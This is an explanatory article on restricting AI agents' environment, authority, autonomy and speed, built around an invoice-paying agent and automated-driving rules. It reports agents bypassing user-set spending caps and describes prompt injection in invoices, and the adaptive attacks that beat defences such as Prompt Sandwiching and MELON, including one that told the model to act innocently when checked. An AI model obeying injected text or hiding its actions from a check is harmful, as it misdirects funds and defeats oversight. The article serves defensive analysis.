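# Restricting AI systems to their intended environments and limiting their autonomy and speed under attack

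## The restrictions and the problem they address

An AI system that works well in the conditions it was designed for can fail when someone uses it elsewhere. It can also fail even in those conditions if someone attacks it. Better training and testing help with both problems but haven't solved either yet, so regulators and operators also limit where a system runs, what it can reach, what it may do without a person's approval, and how fast it may act. Armed forces and stock exchanges used similar restrictions on much simpler software before anyone applied them to AI agents.

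An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, with little or no human intervention. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and the tools are ordinary software such as a mailbox, a web browser or a bank's payment system. Restricting an agent usually makes it both safer and less useful, and most of the disagreement is about how much usefulness to give up.

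### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company connects an AI agent to the mailbox where suppliers send their invoices. The agent opens each email, reads the invoice, identifies the supplier, and pays. Companies already let AI do some accounts-payable work (paying suppliers) from start to finish with minimal human intervention, according to Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*.

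The agent's operating domain is the stated set of conditions its designers built it to work in, which here might be English-language PDF invoices from suppliers already in the company's records. Its autonomy is how much it may decide and do without a person's approval. Its authority is the data it may read and the actions its permissions allow, such as which account it can draw on and how large a payment the bank will accept from it. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. It might spend from a petty-cash account without approval, or need a signature for every transfer out of an account that holds millions.

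Everything in the mailbox is untrusted input, meaning that an outsider could have written or altered it. Most of it is harmless, but some may be malicious input, which an attacker creates to cause a wrong or harmful action. Attacks on language models typically use prompt injection, which is text that the model receives as data but follows as an instruction.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the CV for interview. Databases had a problem that looks similar, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers fixed it by specifying in advance which part of a query is command and which part is data. A language model has no such separation, because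 it receives its owner's instructions and text from strangers as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix this, and advises designers to work on limiting the damage.

Criminals already use prompt injection. In October 2026 the email security firm Sublime Security saw fake invoices for about $88,000 that contained instructions for AI agents, hidden from human readers. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection* page lists the campaign, and Trent (2026) describes it more fully in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. When Sublime tried the technique on several models, some flagged it and others repeated the hidden text in their summaries, so the danger depends partly on the model. The same month, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had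 found phishing emails aimed at both people and AI assistants. Mascellino's earlier report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), covered websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

A company that cannot make a model immune to attack can still limit what a hijacked agent can do. It can restrict the agent's environment, for instance by accepting only PDF invoices from known suppliers. It can also reduce the agent's authority, require a person's approval before the agent transfers money, and cap how many actions the agent may take in a given time (a rate limit).

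Microsoft's Payables Agent, part of its Business Central accounting software, has some version of all four. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent is meant for standard invoices from known vendors, which must arrive as PDF attachments in a monitored mailbox. It drafts invoices but never posts them itself, and a person must approve before it adds a new vendor or turns a draft into a purchase invoice. It handles at most 100 emails a day. Microsoft lists this cap among the product's limitations, so it may not have been intended as a defense against attackers, but it still slows them. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* describes a default permission set that limits the agent's authority to the records and screens that invoice processing needs.

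Another Microsoft page, *Payables Agent*, recommends not giving vendors the mailbox address, so that employees see each invoice first and can spot fraud. This confines the agent's environment strongly, but someone then has to forward the invoices by hand, which is some of the work the company bought the agent to avoid.

Pressure to loosen such checks appears early. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* described a process in which a supervisor reviewed each email, and stated that some steps would later become optional. In the setup guide, that review is now an option controlled by a checkbox, and the FAQ mentions that users can skip email verification "for faster processing".

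### What a hijack costs

A rough model helps to compare the restrictions:

*expected loss = chance of hijack × harm per minute × minutes until stopped*

The harm itself (the product of the last two terms) cannot exceed the agent's total authority, which for a payment agent is all the money it can move.

In a hypothetical example, each malicious email has a 2% chance of hijacking the agent. A hijacked agent sends the attacker 20 payments a minute of $5,000 each, and the company takes 30 minutes to notice and shut it off. The attacker gets 20 × $5,000 × 30, or $3 million, so the expected loss per malicious email is 2% of that, or $60,000. If the agent were limited to one payment a minute and nothing else changed, a hijack would cost $150,000 and the expected loss would be $3,000.

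Confining the agent to its intended environment lowers the chance of a hijack, because fewer malicious emails reach the model. A speed limit lowers the harm per minute. Reducing the agent's authority lowers the harm per minute if the limit applies to each payment, and the maximum harm if it applies to the total. Requiring approval mostly shortens the time until someone stops the agent. A clerk who checks every payment may reject the first false one and switch the agent off before any money is lost, but approving payments unread only delays them.

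| Single change to the agent | Chance of hijack | Loss if hijacked | Expected loss per malicious email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $3,000,000 | $60,000 |
| Someone notices after 5 minutes | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff keep out nine in ten malicious emails | 0.2% | $3,000,000 | $6,000 |
| One payment a minute | 2% | $150,000 | $3,000 |
| Agent can move $50,000 in total | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 |

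The table overstates the benefit of the speed limit because it assumes that somebody is watching, and attackers can choose a time when nobody is. If a hijack starts at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until eight on Monday morning, it runs for 62 hours. At one payment a minute, the slow agent makes 3,720 payments and loses $18.6 million, if the account holds that much. That is about six times what the fast agent loses in its half hour under supervision.

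A ceiling on total authority limits losses even when no one is watching the agent. With a $50,000 ceiling, the fast agent runs out of money in 30 seconds and the slow one in ten minutes, so a company that needs half an hour to notice loses $50,000 either way. Slowing the agent helps only if the company can react within those ten minutes. A limit on the number of payments also doesn't restrict their size, so an agent whose only limit is one payment an hour can still pay an $88,000 invoice.

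A spending cap has to be enforced outside the agent, in the bank's systems or the company's payment software, because an attacker can override a limit written only in the agent's instructions. Nine of the ten frontier models that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

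The 2% is the least reliable number in the model because it describes one email, and emails cost almost nothing to send. If each of a hundred malicious emails has an independent 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. The expected loss of $60,000 is also misleading, because it averages a 98% chance of losing nothing with a 2% chance of losing $3 million, which many small companies would not survive.

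The terms also affect one another. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a procurement agent much like this one. To reduce friction, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent does this under its own trusted identity, the logs look normal and nobody raises the alarm for a while. In the model's terms, too much authority has raised the ceiling and lengthened the time until someone stops the agent.

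Limiting an agent's speed also delays legitimate work. If 2,000 genuine invoices arrive at the end of the month, an agent that pays one a minute needs more than 33 hours to clear them, while one that pays 20 a minute needs an hour and forty minutes. Whether the delay matters depends on the business. An invoice due in thirty days can wait until tomorrow, but the business would lose an early-payment discount that expires tonight.

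### Who gains from a failure

The model applies an older idea about weapons to payments. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, asked how much damage an autonomous weapon could do between the moment it starts to go wrong and the moment a person corrects it. The answer depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the weapon engages targets, how long correction takes, how far the weapon can reach and how much ammunition it carries. The payment agent's equivalent of ammunition is the bank balance. Scharre also counted every copy of a weapon in service, because a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. Similarly, if a vendor sells an invoice agent to thousands of companies, an email that hijacks one customer's agent has a fair chance of hijacking another's.

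Speed and autonomy are hard to separate, as Scharre's classification of human control shows. A semi-autonomous system performs a task, then waits for a person's approval. A supervised system continues unless a person stops it. With a fully autonomous system, nobody can intervene in time. A supervised system that acts faster than its supervisor can react is therefore fully autonomous in practice. Scharre's example is a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where an inattentive person's ability to grab the wheel is "merely the illusion of control". Similarly, a clerk supervising the payment agent at 20 payments a minute has three seconds to check each one.

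According to Scharre, some settings are different because they are competitive. Everyone involved with a spacecraft or a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, but a weapon has an enemy, who may break into it, feed it false data, or learn its habits and exploit them. Operators want a machine to behave predictably, but this also lets an adversary plan around it. If the payment agent needs approval only above $1,000, a fraudster who learns of the rule will send bills for $990.

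Competition also discourages caution. An army that waits for a human decision may lose to one that does not, and a slow trading program may lose money to a faster one. As Scharre points out, regulators can halt everyone in a stock market at once, but nobody can do the same in a war. The payment agent is an easier case than most weapons or trading systems because the company loses fairly little by slowing it down, although fraudsters gain a great deal when it fails.

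Two early policy proposals gave practical advice for situations where an adversary is present. In a 2018 white paper, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, advised militaries to avoid machine learning wherever adversaries can supply its input, directly or in a foreseeable indirect way, until researchers understand the attacks better and can defend against them. EFF also expected that rival powers would be tempted to race, urged them to resist, and recommended international agreements.

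In an office, a strict reading of the rule about input forbids the payment agent, since any stranger with the address can write to it. But EFF also sorted uses by function, and that test favors the agent, because EFF thought logistics might be much less risky and paying suppliers is about as close to logistics as office work gets. The two tests also conflict on defensive cybersecurity, which EFF recommended as a good use of machine learning, although much of what such software examines comes from attackers. Exposure to outside input seems the better guide to whether an attack can happen at all, but not to how bad the attack would be.

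In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) proposed that organisations run an "AI suitability test" before building an AI system. They would ask what value the system adds, how easily an adversary could attack it, what damage an attack would do, what would be lost without the system, and whether alternatives exist. The result could be full autonomy, a mixture of AI and human control, or no AI. Comiter also wanted regulators to apply the test to systems already in service, and to treat a company more leniently after an attack if it had made the assessment in good faith.

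One of Comiter's worked examples is a filter for extremist posts on a social network. The filter is easy to attack, but AI suits the job because a successful attack leaves the network no worse off than having no filter, and nothing else can handle the volume. The payment agent is also easy to attack, but a hijack leaves the company much worse off than having no agent, and a clerk is a good alternative. Comiter's test would probably not rule the agent out, but it points towards the mixed arrangement, in which a person keeps the final say over payments. None of the five questions covers speed, which looks like a gap because the same hijack costs twenty times as much when the agent works twenty times as fast.

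Later proposals asked for a written description of the operating domain. *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023), by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, proposes that regulators require an "assurance case" before deployment. This is a documented argument that a system is safe enough in a specific context. For a machine-learning system, it might state the performance expected on particular kinds of input and how the operator will detect other kinds. For the payment agent, detection could mean an alert whenever an invoice arrives from a supplier the company has never paid.

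By 2026 official advice had become blunter. In the guidance with the procurement example, the six agencies tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations should begin with lower-risk uses before expanding "autonomy, privileges and operational scope". Limiting an agent to a $500 account arguably makes paying suppliers a low-risk task, so a company has to decide how much authority the agent will have before it can judge whether the task is low-risk.

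## Why tested reliability fails when an attacker chooses the input

Suppose a company tests its payment agent on 10,000 old invoices, and the agent pays the wrong account once. If 200 invoices arrive each day, that mistake will happen about every fifty days, which many companies would accept. But an attacker who works out what was odd about that one invoice can send another like it tomorrow, and then to every other company with the same agent, and it will work nearly every time.

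The test measured an average over the invoices that normally arrive, while an attacker cares about the worst invoice that anyone could send:

*ordinary error rate = share of normal inputs that cause an error*

*error rate under attack = error rate on the worst input that the attacker can find and send*

In this example, the system fails on 0.01% of ordinary inputs, but an attacker who chooses the input can make it fail close to 100% of the time. A better model might lower the first rate to 0.001%, but the second would stay the same as long as one bad input remained within the attacker's reach. More testing of the same kind doesn't help much, because the inputs an attacker would choose rarely occur in ordinary traffic. A narrow operating domain helps because it leaves the attacker fewer inputs to choose from.

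### Repeated attempts

Attackers usually have to search for a bad input. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1−p)^k*

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and more than 99% in 500. If the defender cuts p to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. An attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed.

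Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack on the model, which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% when the attacker had ten attempts and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% and 99%.

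The shortfall probably arises because some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. If half of an agent's tasks are impossible to hijack and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average success rate is 1%. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because half of the tasks can't be hijacked.

Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts, because p rises as they learn. But failures can also alert the defender. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers will have to refine their attacks, and recommends logging failed tool calls, which could reveal an attack early.

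### The Go programs

A system that performs very well on average can still fail on inputs an attacker chooses, as the board game Go has shown. By 2022 KataGo, a free Go program, played far better than any human. A team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a second program solely to beat it, using a copy of KataGo for practice. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), reported that the attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet human amateurs easily beat the attacking program.

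Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Good players seldom build such rings against each other, so KataGo probably had little practice with them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

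KataGo was still hard to defend after the ring attack became known. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, training new attackers against each. KataGo's developers had already added examples of the ring positions to its training, and a new attacker beat that version 91% of the time. The second defence alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds, after which the last attacker still won 81% of its games. The third, a Go program with a different type of neural network, lost 78%. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

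The Go program should have been easy to defend, because the rules are fixed, the program has one narrow skill, and an attacker can only place stones. The attackers did have a big advantage, though, because they could practise against a copy of the program for as long as they liked. Someone attacking an AI system through a company's mailbox may not have a copy to practise on, but can write anything.

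### Why a language model follows instructions in its data

A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, and any markers between them are also text. Developers can train the model to give the owner's instructions priority. But this is a learned tendency, like KataGo's evaluation of which stones are safe, and an attacker can look for text that defeats it.

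Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, an attack on databases through web forms, by ensuring that the database cannot execute an outsider's text, whatever it contains. This protection doesn't depend on a learned tendency. David C worries that security staff will expect an equally dependable fix for language models. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions", for example, fails because an attacker can reword it in endless ways.

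David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but in David C's view language models are "inherently confusable", and one may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The history of SQL injection isn't encouraging either, even though the attack had a proper fix. It is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the problem. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

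### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers and companies have published many defences against prompt injection, often reporting that almost no attack succeeded in tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attacks in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules). Many of the original tests had used a fixed list of known attacks that were not designed to beat the defence being tested.

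Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack to suit each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes malicious texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. The attack success rate was above 90% against most of the defences. The table shows five defences against prompt injection.

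| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

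Known attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time.

Some of the successful attacks are simple. The Prompt Sandwiching defence repeats the user's request so that the model doesn't lose track of it. One attack bypassed this by presenting the malicious action as a step the model had to complete before doing what the user wanted. The attack on MELON included a note telling the model to behave innocently if it was only summarising a file, which is its task in MELON's second run.

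Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop crude attacks. When humans and the automated search attacked the same cases, the humans collectively broke all of them and the search broke 69%.

The percentages probably overstate the everyday risk. The automated attacks on detectors used the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a fraudster normally couldn't see, and the researchers deliberately ignored what an attack would cost. Even so, a defence that stops 98% of known attacks but only 4% of new ones offers little protection against anyone willing to write a new one.

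### Attack success rates in 2026

Developers now train models against attackers that adapt. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for hijacking the defenders, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks. When OpenAI replicated an earlier public contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers found one in 13%. Humans had been the better attackers in the tests by Nasr and colleagues nine months earlier.

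OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now falls for just 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attacker addresses the model as a user. For indirect injections, where the malicious text sits in something like an email or a web page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.)

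Those strong results come from tests with OpenAI's own attacker, which it also uses in training. Sol did much worse on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, which uses attacks that people wrote for public competitions. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates against Sol of 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% within 15. The previous model's rate within 15 attempts was 20.8%, so the new training barely helped on this test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, at 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

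By September the figures for Opus 5 on the same benchmark were 0.4% and 4.8%. Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios in the meantime, so the rise probably reflects a harder test. Anthropic reports the September figures in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, along with its models' results against Shade, an automated Gray Swan attacker that improves its attacks as it goes. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, first in its existing version and then in a stronger one that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

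| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks, 1 attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Competition attacks, 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Older Shade, share of attempts that succeed | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Older Shade, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, share of attempts that succeed | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Stronger Shade, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
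| Stronger Shade with extra safeguards, share of attempts that succeed | 12.80% | 18.21% |
| Stronger Shade with extra safeguards, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The figures for Opus 5 range from 0.4% to 91%, depending on who is attacking and how. They again show that attempts are not independent. If they were, a 2.68% success rate per attempt would probably have let the older Shade break all 40 scenarios with 200 attempts on each, and almost certainly at least 38, but it broke 27.

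The extra safeguards are probes, which inspect what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it. They cut the success rate of the stronger version of Shade against Opus 5 by a factor of five, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. A single successful attack may be enough to cause serious damage if the agent can delete a company's files.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as related to cybersecurity, the system sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger Shade's successful attacks were on requests handled by Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. The safeguard against cybersecurity misuse had exposed a weaker model to hijacking. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

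Anthropic considers the Shade tests much harsher than reality, because Shade practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and each attempt increases the risk of detection. This objection is fair, but attackers can sometimes practise elsewhere first. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulated version to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

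Results for agents that use a web browser look better. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that attackers had hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In Anthropic's September test, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. With the strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. But the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so this result is little evidence of how the new safeguards would hold up against an attacker who adapts to them.

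Progress has also been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the earlier Mythos 5 model and its safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injection than their predecessors, and criticises Anthropic for putting such setbacks beneath a reassuring headline. A model that survives one benchmark may also fail another. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. As a security company, PromptArmor has an interest in such findings, but they may still be correct.

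Failed attacks by amateurs, however many, don't show whether an expert would succeed. Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, discusses a case in which 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent and equally good, we could be 95% confident that their true success rate was below about 0.05%, but the next attacker may be better than all the previous ones. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

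### Fast, smart and secure

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, argue that an agent can have only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security. The OODA loop is a model of combat decisions by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. A fighter pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, and gains an advantage by doing so faster than the enemy. An AI agent runs a similar loop, but an attacker may have written what the agent observes. Acting faster then gives the agent no advantage and leaves less time for checking.

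On this view, a fast and smart agent can't verify its inputs. A smart and secure agent has to check everything slowly, because it can't use AI to do the checking. A fast and secure agent has to use a model with deliberately limited abilities.

Invoice software fits this scheme fairly well. Microsoft's Payables Agent can read varied invoices but waits for a person's approval, which makes it safer and slower. A simple program that pays only when an invoice matches a purchase order to the cent would be fast and hard to manipulate, but useless with a badly scanned bill.

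Raghavan and Schneier also write that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A reader of Schneier's blog objected that shops, hospitals and governments are made up of unreliable people, yet we can rely on them pretty well. Engineering offers some support for this objection. If three components each fail independently 1% of the time, and the system follows the majority, it fails about 0.03% of the time.

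Under attack, however, it is hard to keep safeguards independent. Three copies of one model will tend to fall for the same email, and Nasr and colleagues got past detectors even when the detectors were combined. A well-run company divides control over payments instead of relying only on identical checks. One person requests a payment, another approves it, and the bank enforces a limit that neither of them can change.

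The reader's objection is therefore strongest when the parts fail for different reasons. A payment cap in the bank's software doesn't take email as input, so the wording of an email can't change it. Some designs also limit the damage by keeping untrusted text away from powerful actions. Such safeguards can make a system more secure than the model inside it, which remains easy to fool, but they usually limit what the agent can do. This is close to the trade-off Raghavan and Schneier had in mind.

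Falling attack success rates challenge the trilemma more directly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed the company's hardest direct-injection test a sixth as often as the best OpenAI model from four months earlier, with normal capabilities unaffected. OpenAI also tested whether the model was refusing more legitimate requests, which would make any model look safer, and found that it wasn't. If these results are right, a model can become more secure without becoming less capable. Anthropic's probes stopped most attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is also evidence against the claim that AI can't do the checking.

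The trilemma looks too strong as a strict law, because developers can improve security without an equal loss of speed or ability. But none of these results amounts to the kind of security that a parameterised query provides. In July 2026, Schneier thought that preventing prompt injection was impossible in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". One commenter doubted the first part, because the research Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks, and because a future type of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Current evidence doesn't rule out such a model, but companies have to decide what to do with the models they have.

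For the payment agent, the value of a more robust model depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If the chance of a hijack fell from 2% to 0.1% per malicious email, the expected loss per email would fall from $60,000 to $3,000. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who could send 1,000 emails unnoticed would still have a 63% chance of getting the $3 million. If the company noticed the campaign and closed the mailbox after 20 emails, that chance would be 2%.

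## Operating domains in automated driving

Some of the most detailed rules for keeping an AI system within its operating domain apply to cars. Automotive engineers call this domain the operational design domain (ODD). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, defines the ODD to include limits on place, weather, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic.

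An automated driving system does all the driving inside its domain, from steering to detecting pedestrians. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, leaves a person responsible for watching the road. Most rules about domains apply only to automated driving systems.

A robotaxi company in a warm, dry city might declare an operating domain of 100 square kilometres of streets with speed limits up to 70 km/h, day or night, without snow or thick fog. The company would have to show that its cars drive safely under those conditions and stop safely when the conditions no longer hold.

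### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main duties. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its tests are credible, record safety data in the vehicle, and keep monitoring performance after sale. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

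The manufacturer also writes a safety case to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, much like the assurance case that MITRE proposed for AI in general.

The two sets of rules have much the same technical content but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

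Regulation 185 is not in force yet. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News expected the new rules to take effect sooner, within about a month.

The global regulation binds manufacturers only where a government writes it into national law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member should start a process to adopt some or all of it, and give written reasons if it finds it can't. The law firm Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't adopt the text, though it may still influence American regulators and manufacturers.

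| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturers seeking EU approval for driverless vehicles | In force, amended in March |
| UN Regulation 185 | Members of the 1958 agreement that apply it, and manufacturers seeking approval from them | Open to objections until late January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Members of the 1998 agreement, which should consider adopting it | Adopted, with no direct effect on manufacturers |
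| California's permits | Companies testing or deploying driverless vehicles in the state | In force |

Neither UN text sets a maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation requires that a system "shall not cause a collision" but contains no measurable performance thresholds. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly. It also lets each manufacturer propose the standard of proof for its own product, so the authority needs the staff and expertise to challenge a weak safety case.

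### Declaring and testing the domain

The manufacturer chooses the domain. According to Sidley, the draft global regulation requires the manufacturer to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the system will meet. The EU regulation lists conditions that the vehicle must recognise, including rain, snow, fog, light level, time of day, lane markings and road category.

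A narrow domain is easier to defend but brings in less revenue. A robotaxi company could exclude night driving and halve its testing, but it would lose its evening customers. EU law limits the choice further by allowing approval of driverless vehicles only for a predefined area, a fixed route or parking.

There is still no common vocabulary for describing a domain. The UN working group listed a standard way to describe the ODD among the items missing from its first version, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Two companies can both declare that they drive in "light rain" and mean different things, which makes their safety records hard to compare.

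Nobody can test every combination of conditions. Seven conditions at four levels each give 16,384 combinations, before adding traffic. Conditions also interact, so 70 km/h might be safe on a dry road at noon but dangerous on a wet one at night. Manufacturers therefore combine simulation, track tests and drives on public roads. The EU regulation divides the scenarios into ordinary traffic, critical situations such as a sudden obstacle, and failures of the vehicle's own parts.

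Guidance that the European Commission has proposed for the UN rules would allow the authority to run its own tests inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it. A test outside the domain checks that the car detects this and stops. For the robotaxi, an assessor might order a trip that ends one street beyond the service area, or simulate fog that starts halfway through a ride.

### Reaching the boundary

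The EU regulation requires a vehicle to anticipate leaving its domain as well as to detect that it has left. At the boundary it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stop in the safest possible place, and warn the operator if there is one. The vehicle should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At constant braking,

*stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

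At that limit, a car needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 96 metres from 100 km/h, plus the distance it travels before braking starts. If it first detects a fog bank 60 metres ahead, it can stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Finding a safe place to pull over takes longer than stopping in the lane, so a fast vehicle needs a weather forecast or reports from other cars as well as good sensors.

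Once the car has stopped, it can't drive off until a human operator or its own checks confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

The UN rules distinguish systems that rely on a person to take over from systems that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system that relies on a person must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a safe, controlled state. Draft guidance had suggested that systems that don't rely on a person could meet a lower standard for stopping. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), by the engineering standards body SAE, proposed correcting this because both kinds of system must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving their operating domain.

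Handing control of the car to a person is difficult because someone who has been reading for half an hour may not know what is happening on the road. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group proposed stricter handover rules, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The person would have to be physically in position to drive and to have responded properly. The car would give up control gradually and could take it back if the person drove unsafely.

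A fallback can also cause harm. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. The EU regulation requires a vehicle to aim to stop after an accident and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which can injure someone trapped under the vehicle.

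Stopping can also cause problems on a larger scale. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

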